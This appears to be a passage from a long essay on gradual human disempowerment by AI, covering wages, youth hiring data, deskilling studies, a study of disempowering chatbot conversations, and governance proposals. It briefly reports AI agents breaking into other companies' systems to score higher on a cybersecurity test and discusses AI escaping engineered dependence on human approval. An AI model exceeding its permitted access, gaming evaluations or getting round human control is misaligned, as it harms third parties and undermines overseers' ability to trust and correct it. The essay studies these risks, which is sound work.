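Suppose an AI system can do 100 laboratory analyses or translate 10 pages in an hour, while a person can do one analysis or translate two pages. Each page the AI translates takes time it could have used for ten analyses, so a person who translates two pages frees it to do 20 more. As long as computing time is scarce, someone should be willing to pay the person to translate.

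How much a human translator can earn depends on the price of computing. If an hour of the AI's time costs $100 and a page it translates costs $10, a person who translates two pages an hour can earn up to $20 an hour. If new data centres bring the price of an AI hour down to $10, a page costs $1 and the person can earn no more than $2 an hour, even though their comparative advantage in translation hasn't changed.

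Things AI produces would also get cheaper, so an hour's pay would still buy two translated pages. But if rent stayed the same, a worker would need ten times as many hours to pay it. A minimum wage of $15 wouldn't solve the problem, because customers could use the AI instead.

Duvenaud adds that working with people has extra costs, since they can be slow and unreliable in a process built for machines. If checking the translator's work cost $3 an hour, no one would want that work even for free. Similarly, horses were still better than tractors at some jobs, but their number in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960, because many were no longer worth the price of their feed. Unlike horses, however, people can vote and own shares in the companies whose machines replace them.

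### Whether labour's share of income would fall to zero

Labour's share is the part of total income that people earn by working, as opposed to owning things. Whether it falls as machines multiply depends on how easily machines can replace people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is higher when replacement is easier. In a common model where people and machines start out equally important,

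labour's share = Lʳ / (Lʳ + Mʳ), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

L is the number of workers and M is the number of machines. Both start at 1. Total income also starts at 1, and workers get half of it. The table shows what happens if M grows a hundredfold and L stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Total income | Labour's share | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to replace people) | 1.98 | 99% | 1.96 |
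| 1 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 2 | 30.25 | 9% | 2.75 |
| Infinite (perfect replacement) | 50.5 | 1% | 0.5 |

When machines can't easily replace people, human work limits output, and nearly all the income goes to workers. If the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is 2, wages rise more than fivefold, but workers' share of income falls from 50 to 9 percent. If machines can replace people perfectly, wages don't rise even though the economy grows fiftyfold.

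The model leaves out changes in what machines can do. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats work as a collection of tasks of varying complexity, with AI gradually mastering harder ones. Nottingham explains in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that the outcome depends on whether there is a most complex task. Some jobs always remain if people can keep finding tasks harder than those AI has mastered. But if the human brain limits how complex those tasks can be, AI eventually masters them all and labour's share of income collapses.

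Economic history seems to favour the first possibility. In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), Acemoglu and Restrepo describe how new kinds of work can replace those that machines take over, keeping labour's share of income stable. But a new job may only combine old abilities. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI, decides what result is needed, reads the output and judges whether it's good enough. People could do all of that long before AI existed. Nottingham also points out that companies have a reason to automate any job that continues to pay well.

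Wages could fall before AI masters every task. In Korinek and Suh's model, this happens if automation pushes people into the remaining jobs faster than investment creates demand for their labor. A society could slow the fall by reserving jobs such as priest and judge for humans, but it would give up some of the output AI could have produced.

*We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job, and labour's share of income tends towards zero as computing power grows. Everyone would be in the position of the $2 translator. People might still live well, but their income would have to come from something other than work.

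### Employment so far

Nothing so drastic has happened yet. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. Total employment at the firms in the records rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Even in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, it rose by about 4 percent.

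Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. This left employment in the more exposed group 19 percent below where it would be if it had grown at the same rate as in the other group. There was no similar gap for experienced workers. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and base pay hardly changed. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

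Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google attributed an earlier version of the result to interest rates. But the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology companies. Other evidence weakens the case that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when the researchers account for education, some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. The researchers call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

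French data also show a fall in hiring, but suggest a smaller fall in employment. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, compares occupations by how easily AI could do or assist with their tasks. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports its finding that, by March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28 percent in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 percent in the least exposed. That amounts to about 75,000 fewer hires a year in the exposed occupations.

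Departures fell too, by 23 percent in the exposed occupations and 6 percent in the others. If 100 young people had joined an exposed occupation each year and 100 had left, 72 would now join and 77 would leave. The number employed would fall by 5 a year, compared with 28 if departures had not fallen. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

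A November report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US finds that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The 1.5 million figure assumes that the earlier trend would have continued, and the report cautions that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. RAISE US helps workers adapt to AI, and its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

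Canada provides the clearest contrary evidence. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not jobs were exposed to AI. MoneySense reports that a later study by the agency found little evidence that AI caused a decline in youth hiring. Youth employment also weakened in jobs with little exposure to AI. *The Weakest Link* attributes part of young Canadians' difficulties to falling vacancies for cashiers, shelf stackers and similar workers. But the Bank of Canada finds that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations increasingly struggle to find work.

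Together, the studies make it likely that AI has reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, but they don't show that it has reduced the total number of jobs. If AI is responsible, the first people to lose bargaining power are young jobseekers, who had the least to begin with because, unlike employees, they can't threaten to strike or resign.

### Rights that don't depend on being useful

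Qatar is a problem for the idea that states treat people well because states need them. Its citizens make up only about a tenth of the population, and foreigners do nearly all the work. Citizens receive free health care and education and often have well-paid government jobs. The migrants who build the roads and clean the houses have far fewer rights, largely because employers can easily replace them. In Qatar, citizenship protects people much better than usefulness does. But citizens can't vote the emir out, so they depend on the ruling family to keep providing these benefits.

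Welfare payments can last for generations, but governments can usually change them. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court held that workers who had paid into Social Security had no property right to their benefits. Alaska pays every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built with oil money. In 2016, the governor cut the dividend by about half to help close a budget deficit, and the state's highest court upheld the cut.

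Duvenaud expects politics to become harsher if everyone lives on such payments. He compares people competing for a fixed budget to baby birds cheeping for food, because whatever one gets is unavailable to the others. He accepts that people might still cooperate to demand a larger budget.

Ownership gives people an income they don't have to ask for each year, and Davidson is right that it could keep humans rich after their wages disappear. But the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of all household-held shares. Most other people have little to live on apart from wages and public benefits. Shareholders also depend on courts to enforce their claims.

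Votes can protect both welfare and property, and they don't depend on a person's productivity. The best evidence is that rich democracies spend heavily on pensions and health care for retired people, most of whom no longer work or fight, partly because they vote in large numbers. But retired people are in an easier position than a whole population without work would be, because younger people pay for them and expect the same treatment in old age. No democracy has yet had to support most of its adults, although Norway's voters have kept control of a very large income that they didn't earn by working.

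An election result also needs people to carry it out. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Today, a leader who ignores an election result needs soldiers, police and tax officials who will go along. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed only the leader, far fewer people would be able to refuse.

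## People who rely on AI for skill and judgement

In the bargaining example, humans received less once they had lost their skills. Several research groups have tested how well people work without AI after getting used to it, much as biologists remove a symbiont to see how its host copes.

### Doctors after a few months with AI

Doctors perform colonoscopies partly to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the camera's video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres used it on some days and not on others, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

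In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI. That is 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 examined (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 105). The gap remained after the researchers accounted for patients' age and sex.

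The doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients on days when the software was on. AI therefore seemed to help them, but they still did no better than their rate of 28.4 percent without it a few months earlier. The humans in the bargaining example who had lost their skills were in the same position, since they gained from AI but had less than before. The difference between the doctors' two rates could be due to chance, however.

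The drop in unaided detection may have other causes. Poland suspended a screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors were busier and may have seen different patients. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so any adenomas they missed were probably less dangerous. Detection fell most at the centres that had started with the highest rates, which could happen if those rates were partly due to luck. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation. Its search found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skills after using AI.

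In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept that performance fell but call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably spots growths, doctors practise spotting them less and may pay more attention to other tasks, such as inspecting the whole bowel lining. The letter writers argue that this is unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills they need when the software fails. They may be right about patient safety, but a doctor whose skills have shifted still depends more on the software. Budzyń and two of his co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

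In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested how doctors perform after AI software is taken away. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Polyps are growths that may or may not be adenomas.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
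|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing AI than before using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work while the doctors were still using AI on other days.

The Norwegian result has weaknesses too. AI didn't improve the experienced doctors' detection rate, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors had more than a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study at a single Japanese centre, also found that unaided detection did not decline after the centre began using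 AI. Together, the three studies give little reason to think that experienced doctors permanently lose the ability to find adenomas.

### Learning with AI within reach

The experienced doctors had learned their job before AI arrived, but a trainee who uses AI from the start may never learn it. Medical educators call this risk "never-skilling", according to *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026).

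In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar code library and compared those who had an AI assistant with those who didn't.

Engineers who used AI averaged 50 percent on a quiz about the concepts they had just used, while those who worked without it averaged 67 percent, PPC Land reports. The AI users weren't significantly faster. Engineers without AI ran into more errors, which seems to have helped them understand the software library, according to The Decoder. The result also matters for control over AI, because someone who never learned to find mistakes in code can't check the code that AI writes.

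The engineers' scores varied widely with how they used AI. InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026) reports that those who had AI write their code scored below 40 percent, while those who asked it about concepts scored at least 65 percent, about as well as engineers who worked without AI.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger group. In one experiment, adults worked through 11 fraction problems, and some of them had a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the chatbot solved 71 percent of these, compared with 77 percent for those who had worked alone.

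| Use of AI during practice | Share of participants with AI | Problems solved without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or explanations | 27% | 76% |
| None | 12% | 89% |

People chose how to use the chatbot, so the table doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the lower scores. All the groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand, but those who asked for answers may have been less willing to make an effort, and their pay didn't depend on getting the problems right. An earlier experiment found a wider gap, 57 percent for people who had used AI against 74 percent for those who had worked alone, but it excluded people who solved few practice problems. AI could help weaker people solve enough of those problems to stay in, so the researchers removed only 6 of the 191 people with AI, compared with 43 of the 163 working alone.

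These sessions lasted about 15 minutes. Adults who already knew fractions can't have forgotten them in that time, so their lower scores more likely came from missed practice or reduced effort. Liu and colleagues worry that such effects could build up over months of daily use, but their experiments didn't test this.

Trials of AI tutors in schools have lasted longer, and their results differ. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. Teachers in half the classes used Google's Gemini tutor in about half their lessons for eight weeks. Their students' scores rose 0.26 standard deviations more than the other students' scores, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be tiny or very large. Google was testing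 its own product, although an outside firm wrote and ran the tests.

Stronger students gained more. By the trial's estimates, a student who started one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45 standard deviations, while a student who started one standard deviation below average would gain only about 0.06. If that pattern held elsewhere, AI tutoring could leave a society with more experts while doing little for the people who most need new skills.

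*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Students who were behind in maths practised on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with an AI tutor that gave hints instead of answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as one would expect from the platform without AI. The typical student messaged the tutor in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

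A much shorter experiment at Harvard had a better result. Oreopoulos and Low describe how Kestin and colleagues gave physics students one lesson in a well-designed active-learning class and another from an AI tutor built for the course. The students learned roughly twice as much from the AI tutor, but they took the test straight after the lesson, so the experiment didn't measure how much they remembered later.

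The trials tested different tutors on different students, so they can't isolate what made the difference. In Sierra Leone, teachers planned the lessons, students worked in pairs, and only 2 percent of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution. An experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which Oreopoulos and Low also describe, provides better evidence. High school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version that only guided them avoided the harm, though Liu and colleagues describe the same result as a partial improvement. In an experiment with 334 university students, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) also found that AI tutoring helped students learn (*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*).

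AI seems to do the least damage to learning when people use it for hints, questions or explanations and still do the work themselves. This kind of use can even leave them more capable when working without AI than they would otherwise have been. But a student with a deadline may prefer to have AI give the answer, and an employer who pays for finished work may prefer that too.

### Handing over judgement

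People also ask AI what to believe, whom to trust and what to do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how often this goes wrong. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about an argument with her sister. It might wrongly convince her that her sister is plotting against her, decide for her that loyalty doesn't matter, or write a cruel message that she sends and regrets. Neither asking for advice nor following it is disempowering in itself.

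A conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. For example, a conversation might be rated severe for distorted reality if the chatbot confirmed that the government was plotting against the user.

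Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential for distorted beliefs. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as users regretting a message the AI had written. They found that users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and had taken actions that didn't fit their values in 0.018 percent. These are probably underestimates, because many people who regret following advice never tell the chatbot.

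The ratings are less precise than these figures suggest. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a model could do that well while rating every severe case as moderate. Severe cases are also so rare that if the model had wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 1,000 as severe, the false alarms alone would exceed the reported rate.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may reflect a change in who gave ratings. Companies that train models to earn users' approval could therefore make the problem worse unintentionally. Emerson's "cost reduction" is relevant here because people who are comfortable depending on AI have little reason to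 resist it.

Sharma and colleagues use competition to connect their findings to society. They expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. If lawyers who let AI choose their arguments won more clients than lawyers who chose their own, legal work would increasingly express values that the lawyers don't hold, even though every firm still employed lawyers. People could lose influence in this way long before AI could work without them.

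The study doesn't test that step, and its results give some reason for doubt. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 percent of those about software development, where competition between firms is much stronger. The study also rated each conversation separately, so it could miss a manager who slowly stops making her own decisions over hundreds of sensible exchanges.

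### Whether a lost skill can come back

Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as disempowerment. Their example is a navigator who can no longer steer by the stars but has GPS. She can still go where she wants, so her judgement is intact. But her alternative to GPS is worse, and she now depends on whoever runs the satellites. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars but brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy could interfere with GPS.

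The symbiont *Buchnera* can't regain the genes it lost after its host began supplying what they had provided. People stop practising skills for a similar reason, but they keep the ability to learn, and other people or books may still preserve the skill. The US Merchant Marine Academy, for example, had never stopped teaching navigation by the stars.

But human skills are more fragile than genes in one respect, because each generation has to be taught them. A profession that stopped training people to work without AI could lose that ability within one working lifetime, whereas a symbiont might take thousands of generations to lose a working gene.

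Written records don't always contain enough to restore a skill. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material used in some nuclear warheads, in about 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and nearly all the experts had retired or left. Engineers needed years to make Fogbank again. They discovered that the original process had relied on an impurity. The original workers hadn't known the impurity mattered, so even thorough notes would have left it out.

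A profession's skills could become hard to recover while it still had many experts. Suppose 900 surgeons can operate without AI, their careers last 30 years, and 30 of them retire each year. From now on, new surgeons learn only to work with AI. After 25 years, 150 of the original surgeons are still working, and all will retire within five years. If it takes five years to train a surgeon, hardly any of them could finish training a new class before retiring. Patients might not notice the loss, because the AI would still be working.

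That deadline isn't absolute, because retired surgeons could return, other countries might have kept the skill, and AI could help teach it, as the Sierra Leone trial suggests. A society could use AI to become less dependent on AI, if it started before it had to manage without it and the AI's owners allowed it. Rebuilding the skill would be much harder after a sudden loss of access to AI, when hospitals would need surgeons immediately.

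We can't tell from today's data how close any profession is to such a point. Fan (2026) explains in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that records of AI use mostly show people applying expertise they already have, not whether they are developing new expertise. A law firm's output could rise every year while its junior lawyers learned less than their predecessors. Fan argues that existing measurements can't settle whether AI has eroded learning across society, and doesn't claim that it has. Fan proposes linking people's AI use, with their consent, to tests they take without AI, while randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback.

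For a whole profession, the most useful comparison would be between people who trained before AI and people who trained with it, both tested without AI at the same career stage. If the second group scored lower, the skill might still be recoverable, so researchers would also need to measure how long that group took to reach the old standard once they practised without AI. If AI-trained surgeons caught up in three months, a hospital could credibly threaten to drop its AI supplier. But the hospital would have to accept almost any terms the supplier offered if the surgeons were still far behind after three years and few of their teachers were left.

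## Proposals for keeping human leverage

Kulveit and colleagues admit in *Position*, the conference version of their paper, that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. The existing proposals are only partial remedies. Some would keep AI dependent on people or slow its development. Others would protect people who are no longer needed, preserve people's ability to manage without AI, or let people punish or stop it.

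### Keeping AI dependent on people

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum number of humans in any group that can settle a decision in government, the military or critical infrastructure. The minimum would depend on how much legitimacy the decision needs and how important it is that the decision can be reversed.

The protection depends on the exact rule. Suppose a board has two human and three AI directors, and any motion needs three votes.

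| Extra requirement | Trios that can pass a motion | Human support the AI directors need |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | None |
| At least one human in favour | 9 | Either human |
| Both humans in favour | 3 | Both humans |

Requiring one human vote only stops the three AI directors from passing a motion by themselves, and they can still seek that vote from whichever human is easier to persuade. Requiring both human votes gives each human a veto. But the humans can't pass a motion by themselves under any of these rules, and an AI that chose which motions reached the board would keep that influence.

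Required human work also costs money. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949, so stations must pay attendants and can pass the cost on to drivers. The rule has lasted partly because no station can undercut the others by ignoring it. Oregon had a similar law from 1951 but dropped it in 2023. These laws protected jobs but gave attendants no say over the oil industry. Similarly, an official who had to approve 500 AI decisions a day might have little influence over them.

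Foreign competitors are harder to bind. Rivals may still agree when they fear the same outcome. In November 2024, for example, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither country can check whether the other is keeping its word.

AI companies also disagree publicly about how much people should hand over to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) describes a debate over whether humans should willingly step aside. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports the reply of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI should answer to democratic institutions and that people shouldn't give up self-determination for safety or efficiency. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender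 human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports. Castro points out that whether machines should govern is getting harder to separate from how much work and analysis people let them do.

Advocates of a merger between humans and AI would build AI's dependence on humans into the technology. An AI system might need cryptographic approval from several human-supervised systems before it could move money or launch a weapon, or its training might fail without regular feedback from many different people. Advocates cite mitochondria as evidence that mutual dependence lasts. But mitochondria are a poor model for keeping human influence, because they lost most of their genes and can't reproduce without the host.

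Supporters of another version of symbiosis fear that AI will obey its owners too well. They would give AI systems goals of their own so that no dictator could take them over. Society would maintain these systems across generations, much as it maintains universities or a constitutional court. This might stop a dictator, but it could also stop a majority of citizens from correcting a mistake. A constitutional court is safer in that respect because it relies on other people to carry out its rulings.

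Biology offers some support for engineered dependence. Certain plasmids carry genes for a long-lasting poison and a short-lived antidote, so a bacterium that loses the plasmid dies once the antidote runs out. This makes the plasmid hard to discard even if it does nothing useful. But a bacterium that has its own copy of the antidote gene can lose the plasmid safely. An AI company could similarly escape its dependence on humans if it obtained the approval keys or found a way to train without human feedback. A government, however, can forbid companies to look for such an escape and punish those that do.

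### Protecting people who are no longer needed

A government could give everyone shares in AI companies, tax those companies to fund an income for the public, or write protections into the constitution. None of these measures requires people to be economically useful, but someone has to enforce them.

Shares don't always carry influence. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta while owning less than a fifth of the company. A public fund that held non-voting shares in an AI company could collect dividends without having any say in what the company does.

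Governments may respect the public's shares because wealthy investors rely on the same property laws, but they can still single out one owner and leave other people's property rights intact. Henry VIII did this in the 1530s, when he closed about 800 religious houses, took their land and sold much of it to nobles and merchants, who then had a reason to defend the confiscation. The public's shares would be safer if judges, ministers and AI executives held the same kind of shares, because nobody could cancel them without hurting powerful people too.

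Redistribution can also weaken the protection it is meant to provide, because a state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would be in much the same position as one funded mainly by oil.

Constitutional rights depend on enforcement as well. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech and assembly, but the state executed more than 600,000 people over the next two years. Germany's current constitution goes further by forbidding any amendment that removes the protection of human dignity, but its constitutional court has no army to enforce its rulings. A ruler with AI soldiers and police could ignore the court as easily as an election result. Moon and Boudreaux's minimum for the military might therefore protect rights more than stronger constitutional wording would.

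Little in biology supports these proposals. The leafhoppers that may have lost their symbionts after changing their food had no obligation to keep them. Some Endomicrobia may now be useless to their hosts, but if so, they survive only because nothing has yet removed or replaced them. But people support relatives and strangers who can't work, and they can write laws before anyone needs the protection. The best time to demand such laws is while AI companies and governments still need human workers, because workers can still threaten to withhold their labor.

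### Preserving the ability to manage without AI

Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making. That would mean keeping knowledge of how the institution works, forums for deliberation, and people with the necessary expertise.

Airlines already face the risk that automation will erode human skills. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged them to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of autopilot could weaken their ability to recover from an emergency. Whole systems can sometimes return to manual methods too. The Dutch government decided in 2008 to go back to pencil and paper after campaigners showed that its voting machines were insecure. That change was easier than some others would be, because marking a paper ballot takes no training, while people might need years to relearn how to run a power grid without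 AI.

Practicing without AI can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Suppose a hospital performs 10,000 operations a year, and AI reduces the rate of serious complications from 4 to 2 percent. If surgeons do 5 percent of the operations without AI to stay in practice, about ten more patients a year will have serious complications. Simulators could avoid some of that harm, but a hospital that paid for them would have higher costs than one that didn't. A regulator could remove that disadvantage by requiring every hospital to keep its surgeons in practice.

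Under some models of bargaining, maintaining their skills doesn't give humans a stronger position, but those skills would still matter in an emergency, when there would be no time to bargain.

Natural selection can't preserve an unused ability for future needs, but it can preserve one that organisms need from time to time. For example, organelles tend to keep more genes in species that face harsh or changeable conditions. Unlike other organisms, people could deliberately create an occasional need for their skills by holding regular exercises without AI.

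### Keeping the power to punish or stop

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down and fail at a task rather than get around a rule. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training but planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

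The rule about failing addresses a known problem. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused its model training in response, as Axios reports in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company can evidently still stop its own work when something goes wrong.

Microsoft's code addresses disobedient AI better than it addresses concentrated power. A model that always accepted shutdown would make Microsoft's managers more secure, but wouldn't give the public control over them. The code also binds only Microsoft. Amodei wants governments to be able to block the release, training or internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. That would give the power to stop these models to officials whom voters can remove, at least while elections work.

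Legal liability gives private citizens some power to punish AI developers. If an AI system causes a factory fire, the victims can sue its developer, and the risk of paying damages gives the developer a reason to be careful. But liability is less suited to a gradual loss of influence. A citizen can't easily sue over the declining influence of her vote, or identify which of a thousand companies was responsible.

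Governments may also hesitate to punish a company they depend on. In 2013, Eric Holder, the US attorney general, told senators that some banks were so large that it was difficult to prosecute them, because doing so could damage the economy. He later insisted that no bank was too big to prosecute. If a country's hospitals, tax office and army all ran on one company's AI, a prosecutor would have even more reason to worry about the damage a case could cause.

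Punishing an AI supplier is more practical when a society has others, just as a legume can cut off a poor root nodule because other nodules supply nitrogen. If a society produces 100 units with AI and only 10 without it, shutting down its only supplier would reduce output by 90 units. With five equal suppliers, shutting down one would reduce output by about 18 units, or less if the others can expand. That advantage disappears if all five use the same faulty model. Unlike a legume, a government can tell companies in advance what it will punish and let them appeal.

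### A model of governed coexistence

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) combines several of these remedies in a mathematical model of "conditional mutualism under governance". In this model, humans and AI can keep benefiting each other if institutions limit conflict and keep harmful changes reversible.

Each person and each AI system has a score for physical viability, trust and social legitimacy. AI systems also have a score for their freedom to develop. If x stands for all the scores, they change over time at the rate

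b − Ax − νx³

Here b is outside support, and the last term stops scores from growing without limit. A combines four influences:

A = Q + γG + λK − δM

Q is self-regulation, G is governance, K is conflict and M is mutual benefit. The Greek letters say how much weight each receives. Chakraborty proves that the scores settle at the same point from any start if

smallest eigenvalue of (Q + γG + λK) > δ × largest eigenvalue of M

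The eigenvalues measure the weakest combined restraint and the strongest mutual benefit. The consequences are easier to see with only one score. If we leave out the x³ term and set every weight to 1, the score settles at b/(Q + G + K − M), provided that Q + G + K > M. The table uses b = 1 and Q = 1.

| Governance (G) | Conflict (K) | Mutual benefit (M) | Where the score settles |
|---|---|---|---|
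| 0 | 0 | 1 | Nowhere, because it keeps growing |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Adding governance has the same effect here as adding conflict: it makes the stability condition easier to meet and lowers the score. Less mutual benefit also makes the condition easier to meet. "Stable" therefore means only that the scores settle, and people could be badly off when they do. Chakraborty's finding that governance makes stability easier to achieve follows from the decision to give G a plus sign.

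The model also can't represent the change that Kulveit and colleagues fear. It rates how well AI meets human needs and how well humans meet AI's needs, then counts the average of the two ratings as a benefit to each side. If AI supplied everything people needed but needed nothing from them, the ratings would be 1 and 0, and both sides would get 0.5, so AI would still benefit in the model from people it didn't need. The ratings are also fixed, and Chakraborty leaves changes in dependence to future work.

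Chakraborty then simulated a simpler version from 1,225 combinations of starting levels of AI development and governance. Humans and AI coexisted successfully in 52.5 percent of cases, AI dominated in 40.5 percent, and the rest got stuck with little benefit. Since the same society could end up in different states depending on where it started, the proof of a single end point can't apply to this version.

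In the simulation, removing governance led to domination. Too much governance prevented domination but gave a coexistence score of only 0.352, compared with 0.991 in the standard case. The score is low partly because the index counts a high level of AI development as a success, so a society that held AI back would lose points even if its people were doing well.

In Chakraborty's simulations, the starting level of AI development mattered more than the starting level of governance. Chakraborty calls the simulations tests of a stylised model rather than measurements of real societies, so the results are not forecasts. If real societies behaved similarly, rules would work best when governments introduced them before AI became very advanced.

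### Slowing the change

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, though no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

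Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using each model that advances the frontier to help develop more capable ones, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, suggests the law should at first require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

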